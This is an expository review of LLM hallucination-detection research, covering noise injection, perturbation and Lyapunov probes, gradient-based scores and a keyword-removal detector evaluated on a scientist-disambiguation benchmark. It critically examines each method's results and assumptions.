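*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, first posted in February 2025, describes the simplest of the three methods. The method adds small random numbers from a uniform distribution to the MLP activations in the model's upper layers. The model answers the question ten times with fresh noise each time, and the score is the entropy of the ten final answers.

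The reasoning behind this concerns the model's weights. Training ends with one set of weights, but many others would fit the training text about as well. Ideally, a prediction would average over all of them:

p(a | q, D) = ∫ p(a | q, w) p(w | D) dw

Here a is an answer, q is the question, w is a set of weights and D is the training data, so p(w | D) is how plausible those weights are given the data. Nearly all plausible weights should produce a fact that appears many times in the data, but different weights should produce different answers when the data don't settle the question. This disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty that Xiao and Wang estimated by training several copies of each model.

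Training many copies of a large model to check its answers would take too much compute, so researchers add noise to a single model instead. Adding a vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, the constant it already adds, so each draw of noise gives a slightly different model. But these models are all similar to the original, and random noise is only a rough substitute for other weights that fit the data.

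Suppose ordinary sampling gives "Portland" as Brenda Johnston's birthplace eight times and "Boston" twice, for an entropy of 0.50. With noise, the ten answers might split five, three and two among three cities, raising the entropy to 1.03. If all ten answers for Obama are "Honolulu" both with and without noise, that entropy stays at 0, and the noise has widened the difference in entropy between a guess and a well-learned fact.

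In the paper's case study, adding noise to ordinary sampling raised the AUROC from 71.56% to 76.14%. The case study used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, so this result is about reasoning. The other tasks included CSQA, which tests common-sense reasoning, and TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. The gains on TriviaQA were smaller, perhaps because noise can disrupt a maths solution at any of many steps, while a factual answer such as the name of a city takes only a token or two.

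### A learned sentence after the answer

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, disturb the model while it judges an answer it has already given. They show it the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is true, then repeat this with an extra sentence after the answer. The extra sentence changes the model's input, but they take their measurements inside the network.

The model writes the first version of the extra sentence itself, under instructions to add something stylistic that leaves the meaning alone. A small trained network then adjusts the sentence's embeddings, so the result need not correspond to any real words. Luo and colleagues take a vector from a middle layer in each of the two runs, pass both through a second trained network, called the encoder, and compare the results:

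shift = 1 − cos(z, z′)

Here z is the encoded vector without the extra sentence, and z′ is the encoded vector with it. A large shift from z to z′ counts as a sign that the answer is true.

There is an argument for this, though one might expect the reverse. A distraction might lower a model's confidence in a right answer from 90% to 60%, but confidence in a wrong answer that starts at 40% has less room to fall. This holds only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers. If it were 90% sure of the wrong answer, "Chicago", its confidence could fall as far as if it were 90% sure of the right one, "Honolulu".

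With 100 labelled answers for training, the method had an average AUROC of 0.75 for a Llama model, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary linear probe. For a Qwen model, the figures were 0.73 and 0.68. Two of the four question sets supply a passage that contains the answer, so only TruthfulQA and TriviaQA test recall. For Llama on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.785, almost as high as the method's 0.791.

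The advantage over the probe mostly disappeared with more training data. These are the AUROCs for Llama on TruthfulQA:

| Labelled answers | Linear probe | *Shaking to Reveal* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| 200 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| 300 | 0.734 | 0.721 |
| 400 | 0.742 | 0.749 |
| 500 | 0.741 | 0.753 |
| 512 | 0.767 | 0.772 |

The probe's score rose by 0.027 when the training set grew from 500 answers to 512. Twelve more examples should hardly matter, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

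Do true answers naturally shift more, or does the training make them do so? The training penalties are

right answer: max(0, cos(z, z′) − 0.3)

wrong answer: max(0, 0.7 − cos(z, z′))

The first penalises a right answer whose vector moves too little, and the second penalises a wrong answer whose vector moves too much. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the system to produce the result they report. The encoder could even work as an ordinary probe, by detecting whatever marks an answer as true and turning it into a large shift. Without the encoder, the average AUROC for Llama fell from 0.75 to 0.66, below the linear probe's.

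Luo and colleagues tried to check the direction by reversing the objective, and the average fell to 0.68. But they did this by swapping the two thresholds, which by the published formulas weakens the original objective rather than reversing it. After the swap, the training penalises a right answer only if the cosine is above 0.7 and a wrong answer only if it is below 0.3, so a cosine of 0.5 is never penalised. The drop therefore shows that weaker training gives a worse detector, but it gives little evidence about which answers shift more on their own.

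### A probe trained to lose confidence

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, start from the opposite picture. They draw on the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on whether a system settles again after a small disturbance. They divide the space of a model's hidden states into three regions. In the first, the model has learned the answer, and small disturbances don't change its response. In the second, it hasn't learned the answer and consistently declines to give one. The third is an unstable boundary between them, where a small disturbance can change the response. They expect most hallucinations to occur at this boundary.

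To train the probe, they disturb the questions by replacing words or inserting random tokens, and disturb the hidden states by adding Gaussian noise. They measure the size of the disturbance, δ, as one minus the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed states. The probe reads states from three layers, together with δ, and returns a confidence V that the model can answer correctly. Its training loss is

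loss = (error on undisturbed states) + λ · max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

The second term penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows.

As a check, Luan and colleagues show that the trained probe's average confidence falls smoothly as δ increases, from 0.80 to 0.50 for a Qwen model, while an ordinary probe's confidence goes up and down. This confirms that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that known facts occupy stable regions, because the loss requires the fall for right and wrong answers alike. The probe also receives δ as an input, so it could lower its confidence whenever δ is large, whatever the hidden states contain.

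Luan and colleagues score the probes by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scoring gives an AUPRC equal to the share of questions the model answers correctly, whereas it gives an AUROC of 0.5, so these percentages can't be compared with AUROCs. In the table, "decay rule" means the second term of the loss.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
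| TriviaQA: ordinary probe | 76.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 | 63.3 |
| TriviaQA: Lyapunov probe | 83.1 | 86.5 | 79.5 | 65.5 |
| TriviaQA: without disturbed examples | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA: without the decay rule | 78.1 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 62.5 |
| PopQA: ordinary probe | 61.9 | 60.8 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| PopQA: Lyapunov probe | 63.4 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 61.2 |

The gain over an ordinary probe averages 5.5 points on TriviaQA and 2.0 on PopQA. Across all four text benchmarks it averages about 2.3 points, although the paper's text gives 6.2%.

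Disturbance seems to contribute little of this gain. Removing the disturbed examples lowered Llama-3's score by four points but changed the other three models' scores by less than one. Removing the decay rule lowered every model's score by three to five points. It is unclear why a rule about disturbances should help when examples of them mostly don't. Perhaps the rule just keeps the probe from overfitting its training data. Restricting the probe to a single layer lowered scores by two to six points, so some of the gain comes from reading several layers.

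When Luan and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, it scored 9 to 21 points lower than a probe trained on PopQA. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to TriviaQA, though it still did far better than answer probability.

### Which answers are more stable?

The three methods disturb and measure different things.

| | Noise injection | *Shaking to Reveal* | Lyapunov probes |
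|---|---|---|---|
| What it disturbs | Activations in upper layers | The input, after the answer | The question's wording and the hidden states, in training |
| What it measures | Entropy of ten final answers | Shift in an encoded hidden state | A probe's confidence |
| What it expects of right answers | They stay the same | They shift more | They lie in a stable region |
| What training adds | No trained detector | Makes right answers shift more and wrong ones less | Teaches right from wrong, and makes confidence fall with disturbance |

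Noise injection and *Shaking to Reveal* don't necessarily conflict, because a large internal change can leave the final answer the same. Suppose a distraction lowers a model's belief in a right answer from 0.95 to 0.75, and its belief in a wrong one from 0.52 to 0.48. Belief in the right answer fell five times as much, but only belief in the wrong answer dropped below 0.5. The right answer would therefore rate as less stable under a method that measures the size of the change, but more stable under one that checks whether the verdict changes.

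The claims of Luo and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Luan and colleagues, because both concern hidden states. If known facts lay in stable regions, a small disturbance should move their hidden states less, but Luo and colleagues say it moves them more. Neither paper's main results settle this part of the disagreement, because in both cases the training rewards the expected pattern. A fair test would apply the same untrained noise to right and wrong answers of equal confidence and compare how far the raw hidden states move.

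A detector can learn from labelled examples which reactions to a disturbance go with errors, without assuming a direction in advance. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues disturb the final hidden states, extract features of the model's reaction and train a classifier to predict from them whether the answer is correct.

### Would noise dislodge "Chicago"?

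The Bayesian argument for noise gives no reason to expect noise to expose errors caused by associations in the training data. Text that ties Obama to Chicago would shape nearly any set of weights that fits the data, so if one set produces an error because of that association, many others may too. An answer can therefore be stable under noise and still be false, because noise tests how firmly the training data determine the answer.

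The gap between the two leading answers suggests the same thing. If the top token's score (its logit) leads the next by a margin m, that token is eᵐ times as probable. Noise changes the answer only if it reverses that lead. If the noise shifts the gap by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, it would overturn a margin of 0.5 in about 40% of runs and a margin of 4 in about 2%. Over ten runs, the answer with the 0.5 margin would almost certainly change at least once, while the answer with the margin of 4 would have a 21% chance of changing.

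Huang and colleagues found margins of about this size. In a Mistral chat model, the wrong answer's margin stayed near zero through most of the network, then rose above 4 in the last 15% of the layers. Margins for right answers with the same final confidence followed much the same pattern, so noise might affect both about equally. But Huang and colleagues didn't add noise, and it could still work. If the answer is undecided until the last few layers, noise added before then might change which answer the model gives.

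Yu and colleagues found that errors with stronger associations were less robust (0.45, against 0.86), which seems to suggest the opposite. But they used large amounts of noise, and both groups of errors had high entropy, so most of those errors probably weren't confident ones.

None of the three detector papers tests confident or association-driven errors separately. Luo and colleagues come closest with their test on TruthfulQA, where their method had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama and semantic entropy had 0.59, but they don't say how many of the errors were confident. Luan and colleagues' scheme has no region for such errors. Its two stable regions are for answers the model knows and questions it declines, so "Chicago", which may be stable and false, fits neither.

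Other work does look at confident errors. *Beyond Output Confidence* (2026) combines ordinary uncertainty with a measure of how stable an answer is over several randomised passes through the model. The combined score beat uncertainty-only methods, with larger gains on adversarially constructed hallucinations. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the model with other models instead of noisy versions of itself. When the model's own samples showed low uncertainty, the models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones.

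Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) report the most direct test in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. They define a stubborn hallucination as a wrong answer whose probabilities hardly change under small noise, just as those of a well-learned fact hardly change. They propose that the two differ in how much noise changes the gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would make the model's answer more likely. They suggest that many parts of the network support a real fact, while a memorised error depends on a precise setting of the weights, so noise should change the error's gradient more.

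Their score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where g and g′ are the gradients in the last layer before and after they add noise to the input embeddings, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. To test it, they sampled five answers to each question and kept the questions on which the answers mostly agreed in meaning. On these, the score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 for two Llama models, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Its lead over the best rival was about 0.12 on SQuAD, but only 0.005 to 0.03 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

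The selection also seems to have been loose. Semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.5 if all five samples had agreed every time, so its AUROC of 0.71 means some answers still varied. These errors were probably less consistent than the ones Tan and colleagues collected.

Confidence may also explain part of the result. The first factor in the score, ‖g‖, involves no noise, and it shrinks towards zero as the answer's probability approaches 1. For a one-token answer, it tends to be about ten times as large at a probability of 0.90 as at 0.99. If the model were slightly less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, this factor alone would help to separate them.

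Liew and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss directly, for 50 right answers and 50 stubborn errors that all had probabilities above 80%. On average, it was 2.5 times as large for the errors. But curvature also falls as confidence rises, and the errors may have been less confident than the right answers within that range. Matching each error with a right answer of the same probability would show how much of the difference in curvature remains.

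Even then, the method might mistake rare facts for errors. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that a model may memorise an obscure fact in the same brittle way as a false one. They consider it reasonable to flag such facts when mistakes have serious consequences, but doing so would mean rejecting correct answers about little-known people.

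## Removing the keyword that drives an answer

Random noise can show that an answer is fragile, but not which part of the question produced it. Tong and colleagues therefore disturb one phrase at a time. One of their questions asks which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but Clapton was also associated with the All-Stars. The model chose him even though the correct answer is Stewart.

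Tong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a stronger link from "Warner Bros. Records" to Clapton than to Stewart. If so, removing that phrase should make Clapton a less likely answer and let the other clue take effect. Their method uses this perturbation to expose the association.

### Competing keys

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "keys" for the learned patterns that compete to determine an answer. Its example is a car wash 50 metres away. When asked whether to walk or drive there, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there too. The phrase "50 metres" activates one key and "car wash" activates another, and the models answer wrongly because the "50 metres" key prevails.

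If x is the question and z is the rest of the prompt, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | z, x) = Σ P(k | z, x) × P(y | z, x, k)

where the sum runs over the keys k. Each term is the probability that the prompt activates a key, multiplied by the probability that the key leads to that answer.

Suppose the model knows the relevant facts. The right key, kᵣ, then almost always leads to the right answer, yᵣ, and the wrong key, k_w, to the wrong answer, y_w. The odds between the answers are therefore about the same as the odds between the keys, which Bayes' rule splits into two ratios:

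P(yᵣ) / P(y_w) ≈ [P(kᵣ | z) / P(k_w | z)] × [P(x | z, kᵣ) / P(x | z, k_w)]

The first ratio compares the keys before the model takes the question into account. The second compares how well the question fits each key.

Two assumptions connect these ratios to the training data. One is that the rest of the prompt favours neither key, so the first ratio depends on how common each key was in training, written π(k). The other is that a question fits a key to the extent that the two occurred together in training. The result is

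P(yᵣ) / P(y_w) ∝ [π(kᵣ) / π(k_w)] × [P_pre(x | kᵣ) / P_pre(x | k_w)]

where P_pre is a probability in the training data. For example, suppose the Clapton key was four times as common as the Stewart key, but the question fits the Stewart key twice as well. If we treat the two sides as equal, the odds are ¼ × 2, or ½, and the model would choose Clapton two times in three.

The second assumption is doubtful because the word "not" turns a clue for Clapton into a clue against him while barely changing which words occur together. A model that handled the negation properly would violate the assumption.

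Hu and colleagues' original version is stricter because it assumes that once the prompt has narrowed the choice to two keys, nothing else in the prompt changes the odds between them. Under this assumption, a model would always prefer the wrong answer when that answer's key was more common. Hu and colleagues present this as a simplified case for keys that rarely occurred together in training. Neither group measured how common the keys were in the models' original training data, so the formula describes this kind of error but doesn't predict which questions will cause it.

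The account resembles Sun and colleagues' view that false associations can outweigh true ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues had described a similar effect in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). They define one condition in a prompt as overshadowing another if the model would give almost the same output without the second. When they asked OLMo who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein.

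### Choosing between similar scientists

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called ScientistQA to test whether models make such errors about facts they have learned. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists and found the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description meant to fit both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. In one question, the description fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, but the added fact is that the scientist did not formulate special relativity, so the answer is Fermi. Hu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both chose Einstein.

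Each of the 2,925 questions comes with two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. The researchers asked these separately to check whether the model knew the fact. In the table, "facts known" is the share of a model's errors for which it answered both yes-or-no questions correctly.

| | Less reasoning: error rate | Less reasoning: facts known | More reasoning: error rate | More reasoning: facts known |
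|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78% | 3.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 58% | 10.3% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 61% | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 55% | 10.6% | 45% |

(Gemini may have an advantage because it helped to write the questions.)

When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong. The models could therefore compare the two people, but without the profiles they often failed to use facts they had learned. The "facts known" figures may be somewhat too high, because a model guessing at random would answer both yes-or-no questions correctly a quarter of the time.

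The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest, so fame doesn't explain the errors. This counts against the simplest reading of π(k), in which the model picks the more common name. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading associations are with particular awards, institutions or roles.

### The effect of one keyword

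Tong and colleagues examined the internals of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,084 ScientistQA questions for which it had learned the deciding facts. It chose the right scientist in 623 of them (57%), only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its right answers may therefore come from associations that happened to favour the right person.

They scored each name by its average log probability per token and defined the margin as the wrong name's score minus the right name's. They then replaced a keyword's embedding with an average embedding and measured how much the margin changed. The keywords were awards, places of education, fields, occupations and positions.

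| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin after removing a keyword | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| Change after removing unrelated words | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Strength of association with one scientist | 0.337 | 0.319 |

A change of 0.453 is large. If both names had four tokens, it would multiply the odds between them by e^(4 × 0.453), or about 6. But the change was slightly larger for right answers, so a large effect is not a sign of error. (Tong and colleagues averaged the changes before dropping the sign. Changes in opposite directions therefore partly cancelled out, and the typical keyword may have had a larger effect than the table suggests.)

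To measure association, they asked the model to describe each scientist and counted how often the keyword appeared. The last row shows the difference between the two scientists' rates, which is also about equal for right and wrong answers, so a strong association is no better as a warning.

Tong and colleagues conclude that a fact shared by two people can be linked more strongly to one of them, and they suspect this is true of "Warner Bros. Records". But according to their appendix, they chose keywords that distinguish one scientist's profile from the other's. If only one of them won an award, the model should mention it mainly for that person. For wrong answers, award keywords came up in 49% of the descriptions of the scientist whose profile listed them and 0.4% of the descriptions of the other. Much of the measured association may therefore be accurate knowledge, which is weak evidence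 about facts that both people share.

It is also unclear which phrase causes the error. In the Einstein example, Hu and colleagues blame the deciding phrase, because "special relativity" points to Einstein if the model overlooks the "not". "All-Stars" could likewise point to Clapton. Removing "All-Stars" might then lead the model to answer Stewart, but the question would no longer have a single right answer.

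### Keywords that pull in opposite directions

Right and wrong answers differed more clearly in how often two keywords in the question had opposite effects. Tong and colleagues took up to six keywords from each question and removed every combination of them. Two keywords compete if removing one moves the margin towards the right answer and removing the other moves it towards the wrong one, each by more than 0.10. On average, 19.3% of keyword pairs competed in questions the model got wrong, compared with 13.7% in questions it got right. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 8.7 percentage points, so it is probably real, but it is too small to identify individual errors.

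They then chose 91 errors with strongly competing keywords and sampled ten answers to each version of the question. These are the average shares of samples that named the right scientist:

| What they removed | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% |
| The keyword favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% |
| Random words of the same length | 38.0% |
| The keyword favouring the right scientist | 15.4% |
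| Both keywords | 25.9% |

The direction of a keyword's effect matters, since removing one keyword corrected some answers and removing the other made the results worse. But these errors may be easier to correct than the "Chicago" error, because the model already named the right scientist in almost four out of ten samples with no words removed.

### Changing how often facts appear in training

None of this shows that training frequency causes the associations, so Tong and colleagues tested that by inventing 50 pairs of people and training three small models further on 40 sentences about each person. In the most unequal version, one person in each pair had 28 sentences linking them to one institution and two linking them to another, and the other person had the reverse. In the balanced version, each person had two sentences linking them to each institution.

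The test question then mentioned an institution that appeared in both people's biographies, so it gave no reason to prefer either person. The table shows how much the margin shifted toward the wrong person when the question used the wrong person's frequent institution instead of the right person's.

| | Balanced training | Most unequal training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
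| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The effect rose with training exposure in all three models and all nine training runs. Like the surname experiment, this is good causal evidence. But the effect was small for Llama, where it would change the odds between two four-token names by about 30%. The paper also doesn't report how many answers became wrong.

They present the experiment as a test of the first ratio in their formula, π(kᵣ)/π(k_w). But every person had the same number of sentences, and only the links to institutions changed, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate that ratio from the second.

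Zhang and colleagues did measure errors when they fine-tuned models on unbalanced facts. As the common condition went from ten times to 100 times as frequent as the rare one, Llama-2-7B's rate of substituting the common answer on questions about dates rose from 46% to 71%. (They measured this relative to how often the model had memorised the common answer.)

### Removing a keyword and looking again

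Tong and colleagues' detector removes the most influential phrase, then measures what drives the answer without it. Two of their examples show why this could help.

In one example, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking, with a margin of 0.67. Removing the phrase about an honorary doctorate changed the margin to −0.33, in favor of Hawking. In the other, the model rightly preferred Shinya Yamanaka, with a margin of −1.63. Removing a phrase about the Canada Gairdner award changed it to −0.01, almost a tie.

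The margin moved by 1.00 in the first case and 1.62 in the second, so judging by the size of the effect would wrongly make the Yamanaka answer look more suspect. The result after removal is more informative. Removing a misleading clue can let the model use a good clue that was already there, but removing the clue behind a right answer may leave nothing strong enough to decide the question.

The detector starts with the model's answer and a rival answer. It divides the question into two-word phrases, blanks out each in turn, and records how the gap between the two answers changes. It then deletes the phrase with the largest effect and repeats the test on the shortened question. If the model had relied on a misleading phrase, another phrase should now have a strong effect and support the rival. If the original answer was right, the remaining effects should be weaker.

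Finally, a logistic regression predicts whether the original answer was right. Its 127 inputs include the changes from both rounds and summaries of the language model's hidden states. It learns from labelled answers, so nobody has to choose a threshold for what counts as a recovery.

### How well the detector works

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT checks whether sampled answers contradict each other. "Best probe" is the highest score among three probes on the model's hidden states.

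| | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.747 |
| Best probe | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.806 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.503 |

DROP tests reading comprehension and GSM8K contains maths problems. The TriviaQA prompts also seem to have included retrieved text, so these results provide little evidence about how models answer short questions from memory.

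On ScientistQA, keyword removal does far better than the uncertainty methods, which score only slightly above chance. Stated confidence was sometimes more useful in the larger models that Hu and colleagues tested. With less reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence was 97 out of 100 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones, but DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning averaged 85 for both.

We would expect the drop from 0.910 to 0.794 when the model lacks the facts. If it guesses between two names, it will often be right by luck, and it may reach a right guess in the same way as a wrong one.

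A fact-checking model that could read both scientists' full profiles did better still, with an AUROC of 0.926 when the facts were known and 0.987 on all of ScientistQA. Tong and colleagues recommend checking reliable evidence directly when it is available.

They also trained the detector on ScientistQA and tested it, without further training, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It scored 0.931 for Llama, 0.850 for Mistral and 0.848 for Qwen, while the best of the three probes scored 0.753 for Llama. The new questions had the same format, with two candidates and a deciding fact, and covered only facts that the model knew. When they also changed the task, by training on TriviaQA and testing on DROP, the detector scored 0.709 for Llama, 0.852 for Mistral and 0.705 for Qwen.

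### Where the score comes from

The detector combines several kinds of information, and removing keywords contributes less than its name suggests. These are the AUROCs on ScientistQA questions whose facts the model knew:

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two answers only | 0.653 | 0.525 | 0.586 |
| Hidden states without any removal | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| First round only | 0.886 | 0.801 | 0.843 |
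| Random phrases instead of chosen ones | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.780 |
| Full detector | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |

(The full detector's score varies by up to 0.01 between these comparisons.)

For Llama and Mistral, a probe on undisturbed hidden states does almost as well as the full detector. It also does much better than the probes in the earlier table, perhaps because it uses the hidden states for both candidate names. The second round of removal adds only about 0.02 for each model. Recovery after removal may well happen, but it accounts for little of the 0.910.

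Removing the keyword helps more when detectors are applied to new subjects. The researchers trained detectors on ScientistQA and tested them on athletes, musicians and buildings. Adding the changes in hidden states after removal raised the AUROC by 0.04 for Llama, 0.14 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen. An ordinary probe may partly learn facts about particular scientists, whereas the changes that follow removal seem to be more general.

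### Four kinds of error

Tong and colleagues use the formula to divide errors into four kinds, each with its own detectors.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Suggested detector | Share of ScientistQA errors | Share of TriviaQA errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The right key leads to no clear answer | Uncertainty or a probe | 43% | 37% |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a wrong answer | Outside evidence | 5% | 48% |
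| Context distraction | The model knows the answer, but the wrong key wins | Keyword removal | 35% | 11% |
| Unstable inference | No key wins consistently | Uncertainty or a probe | 15% | 2% |

(The remaining errors fit none of the four.)

To sort the errors, they first tested the knowledge separately, which gave a probability that the model prefers the correct fact. Below 0.25, they called the error wrong knowledge, and from 0.25 to 0.75, a knowledge deficit. Above 0.75, they sampled six more answers to the original question. Five or six wrong answers meant context distraction, and two to four meant unstable inference. (They used slightly different rules for DROP and GSM8K.)

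The division is sensible, but there is little evidence for matching detectors to errors. Tong and colleagues compare whole benchmarks and don't report how well each detector does on each kind of error. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also criticises existing benchmarks for relying largely on mixed queries.

The results don't fit the scheme very well either. Keyword removal had its highest AUROC on TriviaQA, where only 11% of the errors were cases of context distraction. On GSM8K the share was 47%, but the AUROC was 0.747. Tong and colleagues suggest that distractions in maths may be spread over many steps, so no single phrase is responsible. They also warn against comparing the shares closely, because they tested knowledge differently on each benchmark.

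Combining detectors helped on GSM8K, as we would expect if its errors have several causes. SelfCheckGPT alone had an AUROC of 0.783, and adding keyword removal raised it to 0.821 for all three models.

### Using it on an ordinary question

The main version of the detector needs a rival answer. In ScientistQA and TriviaQA, each question has one right candidate and one wrong one, so the rival is right whenever the model is wrong. To check the answer "Chicago", a user would have to supply "Honolulu" as the rival, and a user who already knew the right answer might not need the detector. For DROP and GSM8K, another language model supplied the rival. If that model sometimes produced the right answer, the detector may have benefited from information that came from outside the model being tested.

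Tong and colleagues also tested a version without a rival answer. On ScientistQA questions with known facts, its AUROC was 0.866 for Llama, 0.736 for Mistral and 0.758 for Qwen, which is 0.04 to 0.10 lower than with a rival. For Qwen on DROP, removing the rival lowered the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.728. On GSM8K, the version without a rival did slightly better for Llama and clearly better for Mistral.

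Both versions need access to the model's embeddings, token probabilities and hidden states, which companies don't usually provide for their leading models. Tong and colleagues suggest deleting keywords from ordinary queries and comparing the answers, but they haven't tested this. The full method is also slow, at about 2.7 seconds per question for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU. Using attention to select phrases for testing cut the time by 37% and lowered the AUROC on ScientistQA by only 0.004 for Llama but 0.026 for Qwen.

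A short question may also contain too few clues. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the main keywords are "Barack Obama" and "born". Removing the name would remove the links to both Honolulu and Chicago, while removing "born" would remove the only word that favours Honolulu over Chicago. The question has no separate misleading phrase to delete, so the recovery that the detector relies on probably wouldn't occur.
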